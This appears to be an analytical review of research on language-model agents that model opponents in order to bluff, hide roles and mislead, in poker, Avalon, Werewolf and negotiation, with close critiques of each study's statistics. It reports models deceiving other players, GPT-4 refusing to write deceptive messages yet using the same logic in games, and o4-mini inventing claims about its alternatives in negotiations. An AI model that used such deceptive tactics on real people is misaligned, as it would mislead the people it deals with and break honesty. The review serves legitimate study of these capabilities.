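1. An observation interpreter turns the numbers that the game software produces into sentences, with the help of a written guide to the rules.
2. Before each game, a review module reads the record of earlier games against this opponent. It notes why the agent won or lost and describes the opponent's habits, such as how often the opponent raises with a king.
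3. During the game, a prediction module combines these habits with the opponent's moves so far and gives a probability for each card the opponent may hold.
4. A planning module proposes several plans, such as raising or folding.
5. An evaluator predicts how the opponent would respond to each plan with each card, estimates the expected gain in chips, and picks a plan. To save money, Guo and colleagues combined it with the planning module in a single prompt.

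The version without an opponent model still reviews past games and compares plans, but it doesn't describe the opponent's habits or predict the opponent's card. The first-order version does both. In the second-order version, the review also covers when the agent's actions are likely to influence the opponent and what the opponent probably believes about how the agent plays each card.

The planning prompt also mentions that the agent may speak or keep silent to confuse its opponent, so this experiment doesn't measure propensity either.

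### A bluff with a jack

One published output shows how the second-order version decides to bluff. The agent holds a jack, the lowest card, and the opponent has just called. The agent estimates from the record of past games that the opponent calls in this position 70% of the time with a jack, 40% with a queen and 20% with a king. It concludes that there is a 70% chance the opponent has a jack, a 20% chance of a queen and a 10% chance of a king. It expects an opponent with a jack to fold to a raise 80% of the time, estimates its own chance of winning at 56%, and decides to raise.

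The agent's reasoning contains two mistakes. First, it overestimates the chance that the opponent has a jack. The agent holds one of the two jacks, so the other five cards are one jack, two queens and two kings. Applying Bayes' rule to the agent's own estimates gives probabilities of about 37% for a jack, 42% for a queen and 21% for a king. Second, the agent leaves out the times it expects the opponent to fold a queen. With both mistakes corrected, the opponent should fold about 46% of the time. The agent assumed that it would win or lose 3 chips, so a raise that loses whenever the opponent calls is profitable only if the opponent folds more than half the time. The bluff would lose about 0.2 chips on average, while the agent expected to gain 0.36.

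Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 often gets such calculations wrong. In another of their sample outputs, GPT-4 multiplies 94% by 12 and gets 15.6. The error made no difference there because folding was the best option anyway.

### Did the opponent models help?

Guo and colleagues compared the three versions in an ablation with 100 games each against DMC, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself:

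| Version | Chips won or lost against DMC | Style of play |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent model | −72 | Calls and checks most often |
| First-order model | −26 | Folds most often |
| Second-order model | +24 | Raises most often |

The first-order agent lost less mainly by folding hands it expected to lose. This made it vulnerable to DMC, which often raises with its weakest cards. The second-order agent raised when DMC's behavior suggested a weak hand, often while holding a weak hand itself. The pattern fits the idea that first-order modeling helps an agent read others, while second-order modeling helps it deceive them.

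Against the stronger program CFR+, the agent lost 89 chips without an opponent model and 22 with the second-order one. CFR+ approximates an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and it balances its bets and folds in roughly the way that makes the bluff above worthless. If the approximation is close, the 67-chip improvement can't come from exploiting CFR+. More likely, the agent played badly without an opponent model, and the added steps corrected some of its mistakes.

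All these figures are noisy. Guo and colleagues stopped at 100 games per comparison because each game cost nearly a dollar, and they give no margins of error. If the result of a game typically varies by about 3 chips, the total over 100 games has a standard error of 30 chips, and the difference between two such totals has a standard error of about 42. The 50-chip difference between the first-order and second-order versions would then be only slightly more than one standard error. The 96-chip difference between the second-order version and the one without an opponent model would be a little over two.

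In a separate test, Guo and colleagues reduced the role of luck by having the agent play the same 50 deals from both seats. The agent beat DMC by 47 chips in total and lost to CFR+ by 15. This supports the direction of the main results, but the test did not include a version of the agent without an opponent model.

Results with other language models are a further reason for caution. Guo and colleagues ran five of them in the same scaffold, and all five beat DMC. Four won more chips than GPT-4, including GPT-3.5 with 49 and Phi-3-medium, a small open-weight model, with 82. GPT-3.5 also lost 200 chips to another trained program, DQN, which suggests that its theory of mind was not strong. Either DMC is easy to beat for an agent with this scaffold, or 100 games are too few to rank the models.

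Most of the GPT-4 agent's winnings had little to do with bluffing. It won a net 189 chips against its four trained opponents, 187 of them from DQN and NFSP. Guo and colleagues report that neither program ever folded, so bluffing could not have made them give up a hand. Against DMC and CFR+, which did fold, the agent won a net of only 2 chips. An opponent model can still help without deception when a player never folds, because knowing this is a good reason to bet more on strong hands.

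Second-order modeling may not explain the bluffs either. One of the two questions added in that version is about when the opponent reacts to the agent's moves, which is a first-order question. In the jack example, the agent predicts folds from a description of how the opponent reacts to raises. It also lists what the opponent may believe about the agent's play, but doesn't use that list in the calculation. The trained programs' strategies were also set before the match, so the agent was exploiting fixed responses to a raise, not changing the programs' beliefs about it.

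### Seeing the opponent's cards

In the main experiments, the agent saw the opponent's card after every game, which makes it much easier to learn how often the opponent bluffs. Guo and colleagues consider this access realistic, but a poker player who folds normally keeps the card hidden.

Without it, the agent bluffed less. It did worse against CFR+, losing 42 chips instead of 22, but better against DMC, winning 51 instead of 24. Guo and colleagues think the extra uncertainty kept the agent from bluffing too much against DMC. That is plausible, since better information can make an agent overconfident, but a 27-chip difference is also what one would expect from chance.

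They explain the losses to CFR+ in a similar way. CFR+ often folds weak hands, and the agent responded by raising more. This works until the agent bluffs so often that calling becomes profitable. CFR+ also sometimes bluffs.

The agent also played limit Texas Hold'em and Coup, but Guo and colleagues describe these games only through examples. In Coup, players hold hidden character cards and may claim to have characters they lack. The agent worked out which character its opponent was missing and pretended to hold that character to block the opponent's actions.

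### Bluffing from memory

Suspicion-Agent bluffs after a series of prompts that direct its attention to the opponent. The agents in *Readable Minds* got no such series, yet those with memory still used opponent models to deceive. The researchers ran 20 sessions of Texas Hold'em, five for each combination of memory and poker advice. In each session, three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands. This produced about 6,000 observations, each of one agent playing one hand. Agents with memory could keep a file of notes between hands, and the others were told not to create any files. No prompt described theory of mind, although the agents without poker advice were told to track their opponents.

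The study distinguishes simple bluffs, in which an agent raises with a weak hand regardless of the opponent, from bluffs based on a prediction that this opponent will fold. In one case, an agent noted that an opponent called Doyle tended to fold to aggression late in a hand. It later raised three times in a row with a nine and a six until Doyle folded. The percentages below are the shares of hands with at least one such bluff:

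| Condition | Simple bluffs | Bluffs based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and poker advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Memory only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Poker advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

The large difference in the last column depends on how the researchers coded the bluffs. Claude Sonnet 4 itself graded the sophistication of the opponent models in 2,950 snapshots of the agents' memory. GPT-4o regraded 127 of them and largely agreed, with a weighted kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This check didn't cover the sorting of bluffs into two types, and the researchers don't state who or what did that sorting. A coder needs some evidence of the agent's reasons to count a bluff as based on an opponent model. The agents without memory left no notes that could provide this evidence, so their zeros may partly reflect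 missing records.

Simple bluffs are less affected by this problem, and memory had no consistent effect on them. Among agents with poker advice, those with memory made more simple bluffs than those without it. Among agents without advice, those with memory made slightly fewer. The same three agents play a whole session together, so the hands are not independent, and for many purposes the sample is five sessions per condition.

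The study can't show whether the notes made deception profitable, because all three players in a session had the same setup and whatever one gained by deceiving the others, the others lost. The researchers instead compared the gap between the richest and poorest player at the end. Among agents with poker advice, the gap averaged about 45,000 chips with memory and 22,500 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The 45,000 figure is also hard to interpret, because the three players started each session with only 30,000 chips in total.

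### When the opponent model is wrong

The notes in *Readable Minds* were not very accurate. The researchers checked 56 labels, such as "aggressive player", against how the labeled opponents played. The labels pointed in the right direction 55.4% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With that accuracy, a player in the bluffing example would earn about as much by following the notes as by bluffing everyone. The notes did contain some information, since the more emphatic labels tended to describe opponents who played unusually (a correlation of 0.36). All the agents were copies of one model, so there may have been little difference between them to detect.

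An opponent model can also be confidently wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing whichever enemy piece secretly holds royal status. Each player can transfer this status to another piece during the game without telling the opponent. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and stated the probability that various enemy pieces were royal. It captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was.

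Several features of the test make this look worse than it is. A correct capture ends the game, so each game can produce at most one success but any number of failures. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be royal. On a separate benchmark, this model's confidence had already been the least reliable of 15 models. Four other configurations of Google and OpenAI models showed the same pattern more weakly, though in small samples. The opponent was a simple program that did not try to mislead the model about its royal piece.

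As Joshi points out, a model can win a game even when its beliefs about the opponent are wrong, so win rates alone aren't enough to detect the error. Acting on wrong beliefs can still hurt a deceiver. In the bluffing example, an agent that is sure its opponent folds 80% of the time expects to gain 2.8 chips per bluff. If the opponent actually folds 20% of the time, the agent loses an average of 0.8 chips per bluff.

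## Hidden-role games: concealing a role from a group

In a hidden-role game, a player speaks to a whole group, whereas a player in two-player poker has only one opponent to mislead. Everyone in the group hears every statement, but they know different things and want different outcomes, so a remark that helps an ally can also reveal the speaker's role to an enemy.

In the six-player version of Avalon, four players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, but two of the four good players know only their own role. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, and everyone discusses the team and votes on it. The members of an approved team then secretly support or sabotage the quest, which fails if anyone sabotages it. Good needs three successful quests to win, and evil needs three failures. One of the good players, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide it, because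 after three successes an evil player called the Assassin can still win the game for evil by naming Merlin. In Werewolf, the werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote to expel someone. The villagers win when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when they make up at least half of the survivors.

### One turn of recursive contemplation

Language models were clumsy Avalon players in 2023. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain-of-thought agent that revealed it was Merlin while objecting to a team, and said the team included an evil player. Another agent, a loyal servant on the good side, accepted the Assassin's argument that a team should include an evil player for balance.

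Wang and colleagues designed recursive contemplation, or ReCon, to prevent such mistakes. It takes a player through four prompts before each speech:

1. The player guesses everyone else's role from the discussion and the results of past quests, and marks each guess "Certain" or "Unknown". It keeps these guesses and updates them on its next turn. This is first-order modeling.
2. It writes down private thoughts about the situation, followed by a draft of its speech.
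3. It considers how each role, good and evil, would interpret the draft, and whether the draft contains clues to its own role. This is second-order modeling.
4. It revises both the thoughts and the speech to improve its chances of winning. The other players see only the revised speech.

Suppose Merlin knows that Player 4 is evil, and the leader has just put Player 4 on the team. Merlin first drafts, "Player 4 is evil, so I oppose this team." In the third step, Merlin considers that a loyal servant would welcome the warning, but the Assassin would wonder how anyone could be so sure. Merlin then revises the speech to say only that Player 4 has done little to earn a place. In a real example from the paper, an agent playing Merlin with ReCon also voiced reservations without revealing what it knew.

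The same prompts work for an evil player. In another example, the Assassin planned in private to neither fully agree nor fully disagree with a proposal, to avoid standing out. It then told the others that the team looked good but that they shouldn't rush to conclusions. Wang and colleagues see the written thoughts as a safety benefit, because a user who reads them can spot a planned deception. They found that the thoughts consistently fit the agents' interests and took this as a sign of reliability, but this is weak evidence because the thoughts may not have influenced the speech.

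GPT-4 refused to write a deceptive message when asked directly, but it used the same deceptive logic when playing Avalon.

The agents still missed inferences that skilled human players make at once. Percival, another good player, knows that two particular players are Merlin and the evil Morgana, but not which is which. In one game, Morgana proposed a team that included Merlin. Merlin knows who is evil and would never have picked Morgana, so Percival could have concluded that the proposer was Morgana, but the agent playing him didn't.

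### What the concealment score measures

Wang and colleagues also scored how well ReCon protects secrets. They had ChatGPT play 20 games and generated four responses to every prompt for a good player: one with full ReCon, one without the first two steps, one without the last two, and one with plain chain of thought. GPT-4 then compared the responses in pairs and picked the better one on each of six qualities, including concealment, logic and persuasiveness. A method's concealment score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 picked its response as the one that revealed less of what the player should have hidden.

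This score covers only Merlin and Percival, because loyal servants have no secret to protect and GPT-4 didn't compare responses from evil players. It therefore doesn't measure how well ReCon helps evil players conceal their roles, or whether the Assassin found Merlin less often. Because ReCon normally uses GPT-4 for its revisions, GPT-4 was probably judging some of its own writing.

ReCon beat chain of thought on all six qualities, but it was less persuasive than Wang and colleagues had expected. They found that thinking in private first made the speeches more concise and removed rousing lines about triumphing over evil. In a sample comparison, an agent playing Percival with chain of thought agreed that the team should include an evil player for balance. GPT-4 called the ReCon speech only "marginally safer" on concealment and the chain-of-thought speech more persuasive.

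Modeling others did not by itself improve concealment. Without the revision stage, guessing others' roles lowered concealment, though it raised nearly every other score. The same happened when the agent skipped the private thinking and only considered how others would hear its draft. One possible reason is that an agent that has just written down its suspicions has more to leak and needs a later step to remove it.

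### Win rates with the scaffold on one side or both

For the win rates, evil can count as the deceiver and good as the target, although Merlin has something to hide as well. Wang and colleagues tested three of the four combinations:

| Evil's win rate | Good without ReCon | Good with ReCon |
|---|---|---|
| Evil without ReCon | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Evil with ReCon | not run | 70.6% |

The 16.7% comes from subtracting ReCon's 83.3% success rate from 100%. Wang and colleagues don't say which side achieved that rate, but they list it next to a baseline of 15.0%, which is the good side's win rate when neither side has the scaffold.

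When both sides use ReCon, the reported win rates are 19.4% for good and 70.6% for evil. These add up to only 90%, although Avalon has no draws, and the gap is not explained. Some games may have ended without a result because an agent broke the required answer format, but it seems more likely that 19.4% is a misprint for 29.4%. If evil won 12 of 17 games, its win rate would be 70.6% and good's would be 29.4%. For samples of under 100 games, a rate of 70.6% is possible only if the number of games is a multiple of 17.

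Evil's win rate fell by 14.4 points when both sides adopted the scaffold. Splitting this total as before gives:

W(1, 1) − W(0, 0) = [70.6 − 16.7] + [16.7 − 85.0] = 53.9 − 68.3 = −14.4

Wang and colleagues conclude from the overall change that ReCon is more useful for detecting deception than for deceiving. The separate results for each side suggest that it also helps deceivers substantially. Against good players with ReCon, evil players gained 54 points by adopting it too. Evil lost ground overall because good players gained even more, but if only the evil side had gone without ReCon, it would have lost most of its games.

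The results don't include games between evil with ReCon and good without it, which is the situation of people who face a better-equipped deceiver. Without ReCon, evil already won 85% of games against good without it. In this setup, ReCon could therefore have raised evil's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and it had far more room to help good.

The overall fall from 85.0% to 70.6% could also easily be due to chance if the samples were small. Wang and colleagues don't state how many games they played, but all the rates in the table fit samples of 17 to 20. The standard error of the difference would then be about 14 points, as large as the difference. The two components are much larger than their standard errors, so the finding that each side benefited against an equipped or unequipped opponent is better supported than the finding about which side benefited more.

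Even if the good side's advantage is real, it may not come from detecting lies. Good players also win by hiding Merlin, and in ReCon's third step, the model checks whether a speech gives away the speaker's role. A team could therefore win more games without catching more liars, because the Assassin guesses wrong more often. Wang and colleagues didn't report how many of the good side's extra wins came from successful quests and how many from hiding Merlin better.

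The evil players also had limited freedom, because their prompt instructed them to sabotage quests by default, even at the risk of exposure. ReCon instructed good players to study quest results, so failed quests gave them more evidence than they would have had against a subtler opponent. ReCon's prompt for guessing roles also includes advice about players who openly claim or hint that they are evil, which suggests that some evil players did so.

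Part of the gain came from a better model. ReCon used GPT-3.5 for the first drafts and GPT-4 for the revisions, whereas the chain-of-thought baseline used only GPT-3.5. When Wang and colleagues ran the baseline entirely on GPT-4, its success rate rose from 15.0% to 40.0%. ReCon's 83.3% is still more than twice that. But ReCon needs four prompts for a speech that chain of thought can produce with one, and Wang and colleagues ran no placebo to control for the extra prompts.

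In the ablations, both perspective steps made a notable difference for good players, while the revision stage mattered more than those steps for evil players. Evil players may therefore have gained more from a second draft than from thinking about their listeners. However, removing the revision stage also removed GPT-4 from the agent, so part of the stage's apparent benefit may have come from using a stronger model. The same problem affects the results for good players, and it doesn't explain why the order of importance differed between the two sides.

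When Claude 2 played the good side, it also did best with full ReCon. Llama 2 could not take part because it consistently failed to answer in the required format.

### Tournaments on a newer model

Two years later, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, included ReCon in tournaments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They needed opponents for an agent that they had trained to speak more persuasively. One of the others was ReAct, a plain scaffold in which the agent reasons in writing and then acts. They ran 500 matches of each game, with seven players in Werewolf and five in Avalon. The win rates for ReAct and ReCon were:

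| Game and side | ReAct | ReCon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, villagers | 17.5% | 24.0% | +6.5 |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 79.0% | 66.7% | −12.3 |
| Avalon, good | 70.5% | 73.2% | +2.7 |
| Avalon, evil | 16.0% | 19.5% | +3.5 |

In Werewolf, the scaffold helped the honest villagers and hurt the deceptive werewolves. The standard errors are about 3 points for villagers and 5 for werewolves, assuming each of the six agent types filled about a sixth of the seats, so both differences are a little over two standard errors from zero. In Avalon, both sides did slightly better with ReCon, but the standard errors are about 4 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from chance.

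The Werewolf result is stronger evidence of a defensive advantage than the original experiment. Ordinary villagers have no secret to protect, so ReCon can help them mainly by improving how they read others or how they argue. The reason the werewolves did worse is less clear. Wang and colleagues wrote ReCon for Avalon, and checking every speech for clues may make a werewolf too cautious to push the group toward an innocent victim. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation, and a drop this large on one model may not occur on another.

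We can't use these numbers to fill in the table of one-sided and universal adoption, because the teams were mixed. A program drew the agent for each seat at random from all six types, so a werewolf with ReCon had a one-in-six chance of a partner with the same scaffold and faced a village with several kinds of agents. Teammates shared wins and losses whatever their scaffold, so a ReCon agent could lose because its partner blundered, and ReAct villagers could win because a ReCon villager made a good case. The tournament thus measures the effect of changing one player's scaffold while the other players' agents are drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues also ran matches in which every member of a team used the same agent, but they left ReCon out of those.

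Mixed teams would make any benefit look smaller, but they probably don't explain why ReCon helped good players so little in Avalon. If ReCon still raised a whole team's win rate by 68 points, as it did in 2023, and each of the three good players contributed equally, switching one of them to ReCon would add about 23 points. It added 2.7. More likely, Gemini 2.5 Flash makes fewer of the mistakes that ReCon was meant to prevent. With plain ReAct, good players already won 70.5% of their games, compared with 15.0% for the good side without ReCon in 2023. The two versions of Avalon differ in their players and roles, so this isn't a clean comparison of the models.

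The scaffold made almost no difference outside these games. In Sotopia, a simulation of conversations in which each character has private goals, ReCon scored 8.45 out of 10 for achieving its goals and ReAct scored 8.43.

Votes are a more direct sign of suspicion than wins. In Werewolf games with one human and six agents, ReCon agents received an average of 2.56 votes per game and ReAct agents received 3.21. These averages pool villagers and werewolves, so the difference could mean that ReCon helped werewolves avoid suspicion, helped villagers avoid it, or both.

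### A player who wants to look guilty

In ordinary Werewolf, villagers can do well by voting out whoever seems most suspicious, without considering players' goals. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes this riskier by adding a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case everyone else loses. The Jester has to look like a werewolf to the villagers without looking like a Jester to the werewolves, who have reason to keep it in the game.

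Each game had ten players: six villagers, a Doctor who could protect one player each night, two werewolves and the Jester. A single model played all the roles in a given game. Mittal tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which were no longer leading models by 2026.

The Jester won 55% of the 60 main games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. In a control experiment, Mittal replaced the Jester with an ordinary villager, and GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of the matching games with a Jester. The control shows that GPT-4.1's villagers could find werewolves when suspicious behavior pointed only to a werewolf.

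The werewolves made the clearest mistakes. They know each other, so when a player who isn't their partner acts like a werewolf, they can infer that the player is either the Jester or an innocent player under false suspicion. They should therefore be very reluctant to expel that player on the first day. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted for the Jester that day in 60% to 70% of games, even though their prompt warned them that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

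Mittal treats the Jester's win rate as a direct measure of failed theory of mind, which seems too strong for the villagers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts and guessed the roles, it recognized the Jester 25.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with four roles. If nothing in the conversation separates the Jester from the two werewolves, villagers can reason perfectly about everyone's aims and still not know whom to expel. Choosing one of the three at random would expel a werewolf two times out of three.

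### Written lessons for the Jester

Mittal then gave the Jester a memory. After each game, the model reviewed what had happened from the Jester's point of view and wrote short lessons about what to do, what to avoid and which tactics had won. It added these to a file, and the Jester read the file before the next game. No other role had one, so this was one-sided adoption by a deceiver. Each cell in this table is based on ten games:

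| Model | Jester wins without lessons | Jester wins with lessons | Villager wins without lessons | Villager wins with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The Jester's extra wins came out of the villagers' total, because the werewolves had almost no wins left to lose. But with so few games, even DeepSeek's improvement from three wins to seven could easily be luck (p = 0.18, Fisher's exact test).

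The order of the wins is another reason to doubt that the lessons help. If they did, the Jester should win more often as the file grows. DeepSeek's Jester won four of its first five games with the file and three of the last five. Llama's went from two wins in the first half to four in the second, but it improved by the same amount without the file, from one win to three.

GPT-4.1 had little to learn in these games. Its Jester won all 13 games in which it spoke on the first day. In the other seven it said nothing that day, and in six of those the werewolves killed it at night, before it could use any advice on how to act suspicious.

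A larger run with GPT-4.1 provides better evidence. In the main games, the Jester always had the same player name, so the model might have learned something about the name. Mittal reran the experiment with roles shuffled before every game. The Jester won 62.5% of 32 games without lessons and 93.3% of 30 games with them, while the villagers' win rate fell from 28.1% to 3.3%. This large effect reverses the small loss in the main run. However, the 30 games with lessons are not independent, because each Jester read what earlier ones had written. A second run might accumulate better or worse advice.

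The loop asked for useful tactics and did not require the model to describe anyone's beliefs. The three models differed in how much they did so anyway. Mittal sorted their 141 lessons with a program that searched for telltale phrases:

- DeepSeek mostly learned to imitate a werewolf, which was the subject of 71% of its lessons. One advised it to keep voting for someone other than the group's main suspect, so that it would look like a stubborn werewolf and not like a villager.
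- GPT-4.1 learned to seem erratic and aggressive and let the others decide what that meant. One lesson recommended accusing several players in quick succession.
- Llama relied more on subtle hints, and 64% of its lessons were simple instructions with no mention of what others would think. One told the Jester to direct suspicion at other players to avoid being the center of attention. That is good advice for a werewolf and terrible advice for a Jester.

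Mittal was most interested in lessons that contrast two impressions, such as looking like a werewolf but not like a villager. Mittal calls these lessons third-order, but they involve only second-order modeling because they concern what other players think of the Jester. They made up 15.4% of DeepSeek's lessons, 4.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. Two language models that judged the lessons separately ranked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Llama in the same order, but gave different percentages.

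DeepSeek wrote the most lessons of this kind and gained the most from the loop in the main games, which Mittal presents as a sign that deeper lessons work better. The other two models don't fit this pattern, since Llama wrote none and gained 20 points, while GPT-4.1 wrote a few and lost 10. If GPT-4.1's result is replaced with its 31-point gain from the shuffled games, all three models fall in the expected order, but there is a one-in-six chance of that happening by luck.

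## Negotiation: using a model of the counterpart's aims

A Werewolf player who reads an opponent correctly can benefit only by making the other team worse off, but a negotiator can use such knowledge to help both sides. Knowing the other side's priorities makes it easier to find a deal that both prefer, but it also makes it easier to mislead them about how much the negotiator gives up in a concession. Knowing their walk-away point, the worst deal they would still accept, shows how far the negotiator can push them.

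### One contract, two ways to reach it

Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on a price and a delivery date. The buyer gets 7 points for the earliest date and 3 for the lowest price. The seller gets 7 points for the highest price and 3 for the latest date. Prices and dates in between earn proportional points, so meeting halfway on both issues gives each of them 5 points. If they know each other's priorities, the seller can offer the earliest delivery in return for the highest price, and each gets 7.

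Now suppose the seller's warehouse is full, so the seller also wants to deliver early and gets its 3 points for the earliest date. An honest seller would say so, and the buyer and seller would only have to split the difference on price. A dishonest seller could pretend to prefer a late date, then agree to an early one in exchange for a high price.

| Seller's true preference | What happens | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
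|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | They meet halfway on both issues | 5 | 5 |
| Late delivery | Seller trades early delivery for a high price | 7 | 7 |
| Early delivery | Seller admits it, and they split the difference on price | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Early delivery | Seller pretends to prefer late delivery and trades it for a high price | 7 | 10 |

The fair trade and the deceptive one lead to the same contract, so the buyer can't tell from the offers whether a trade is fair. The deceptive trade is also efficient, because no other trade would make one party better off without hurting the other. A researcher who measures only efficiency would therefore miss the deception.

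The dishonest seller needs a first-order model to know that the buyer wants early delivery, and a second-order model to know that the buyer doesn't realize the seller wants it too. Exploiting a walk-away point requires less modeling. If the buyer's best alternative is worth 3.5 points, a seller who really prefers late delivery can, without lying, hold out for the highest price and a delivery date halfway between early and late. The seller then gets 8.5 points and the buyer gets 3.5.

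People do feign preferences in this way. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants in a laboratory simulation misrepresented their preference on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing in 28% of their negotiations. Some stated a false preference, while others kept quiet about their real one when the other person made a favorable offer. The strategy worked, but negotiators' aspirations predicted the favorable outcomes better than the accuracy of their perceptions did.

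Language models also lie in negotiations, though not necessarily with much insight into the other side. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most prominently OpenAI's o4-mini, invented claims about their best alternative to a deal. Active listening and empathetic questions, which would help a negotiator learn what the other side wants, made up 30% of the strategies humans used but less than 5% of those used by any model.

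### Knowing the other side's priorities and gaining nothing

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from knowing the other side's priorities in a negotiation. A buyer and a seller with randomly drawn preferences negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, model, color and warranty. An informed agent got a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. Its prompt also included instructions to use the critical items as leverage, never to concede anything without getting something in return, and to leave the other side just enough to accept. The list did not include the other side's walk-away point.

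The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both are open-weight models from 2025. The scores run from 0 at an agent's walk-away point to 1 for its ideal deal. Each number below is the change from negotiations in which neither side had a list:

| Who had a list | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | DeepSeek-R1 buyer | DeepSeek-R1 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
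| Buyer only | +0.016 | −0.007 | −0.013 | +0.037 |
| Seller only | +0.069 | −0.044 | +0.070 | −0.016 |
| Both | +0.080 | −0.028 | +0.041 | +0.029 |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer. With Qwen3, the buyer's gain is more than three standard errors from zero. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors from zero and could be chance. A seller that fully exploited its list would have pushed the buyer close to 0, but the buyer got 0.72.

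These averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. With Qwen3, failures rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller had a list. If a failure counts as 0 for both sides, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stays at about 0.56, so the list helped neither side. With DeepSeek-R1, failures did not increase, and the buyer's gain remains.

The agents had clearly absorbed the lists. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs about the other side from the agents' reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction. By the middle of the negotiation, informed Qwen3 buyers were right more than 70% of the time, and informed sellers reached that level more slowly. This tests reading more than inference, since their prompts contained the answers. Agents without a list also did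 better than chance.

The agents used these beliefs poorly. Sellers tended to move their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted, and usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities in the same turn. Information made this worse, because the informed side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended mostly on the first price mentioned.

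Cosentino and colleagues then tried a scaffold that required both agents, before each offer, to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and the resulting package. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed Qwen3 agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In one example, the agents made proposals that were sensible individually but did not build on each other. The buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a trade-in allowance of $7,000, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

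Part of this accommodating behavior may come from the prompt, which told all agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none. Sellers might use their information better under a prompt that rewarded toughness. The experiment doesn't measure how well agents feign preferences, because Cosentino and colleagues did not check the agents' statements for lies.

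### Agents that misread each other

Outside such an experiment, an agent has to work out the other side's priorities for itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this in *Mind or Message?*. Models from two unnamed families played 160 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings each, which makes 3,125 possible deals, so the researchers could score every deal exactly. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome.

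The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, but their deals were little better than random choices among those acceptable to both sides. They lost an average of 20.5% of the available joint value, compared with 24.1% for random choices. On the issue where both sides agreed, 76.6% of the agents' deals missed the best setting, compared with 75.2% of random choices.

In half of the experiment's conditions, the agents had permission to misrepresent their priorities. Their deals lost 21.6% of the joint value, compared with 19.5% when the prompt asked for honesty, but this difference could be due to chance. A successful lie doesn't necessarily reduce the joint value, as the delivery example shows, so we can't tell from this comparison whether lying got agents better deals for themselves.

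Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and asked a model what each negotiator wanted. They asked nine versions of the question for each side of each negotiation, for a total of 2,880 probes. In the basic version, the model took the position of one negotiator and named the other's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It identified the shared interest only 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the other side's walk-away point were off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model that the other side was senior raised the estimates by 1.10 points and the errors by 1.09, so the estimates were evidently almost always too high. A negotiator who overestimates the other side's walk-away point will offer more than necessary.

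In some probes, Li and colleagues changed only the interests of the model reading the transcript, which played an outsider with a stake in similar deals. When the outsider's priorities matched the negotiator's, the model correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time. When its priorities were the opposite, accuracy fell to 51.6%. Since the transcript was identical, the 15-point difference must come from the model projecting its own preferences onto the negotiator. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and adding a seniority label didn't change it at all.

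The outsider got 53.8% right with an ordinary set of priorities, so nearly all the difference comes from cases where projection happens to be right. A test in which the two parties want similar things would therefore overstate a model's theory of mind.

The model seemed better at second-order questions. When asked what the other side believed about a negotiator's top priority, it matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation better than they track the preferences behind it. However, the same model answered all the questions, so it was partly predicting its own answers, which alone could explain much of the agreement.

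### Why a better model may not mean better steering

Unlike the simulated negotiators of de Weerd and colleagues, a language model can make mistakes both in forming beliefs and in choosing offers based on them. The agents in *Mind or Message?* often had the wrong beliefs, while those in the car negotiations had mostly correct beliefs but made poor offers. Telling a model to write down the other side's priorities doesn't fix poor offers, and it may not fix wrong beliefs.

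More accurate beliefs did not clearly lead to better deals in *Mind or Message?* either. The half of the negotiations with the more accurate beliefs lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%. Agents found the shared interest in 26.7% of the more accurate half and 18.8% of the other half, but with about 77 deals in each, this difference could easily be chance.

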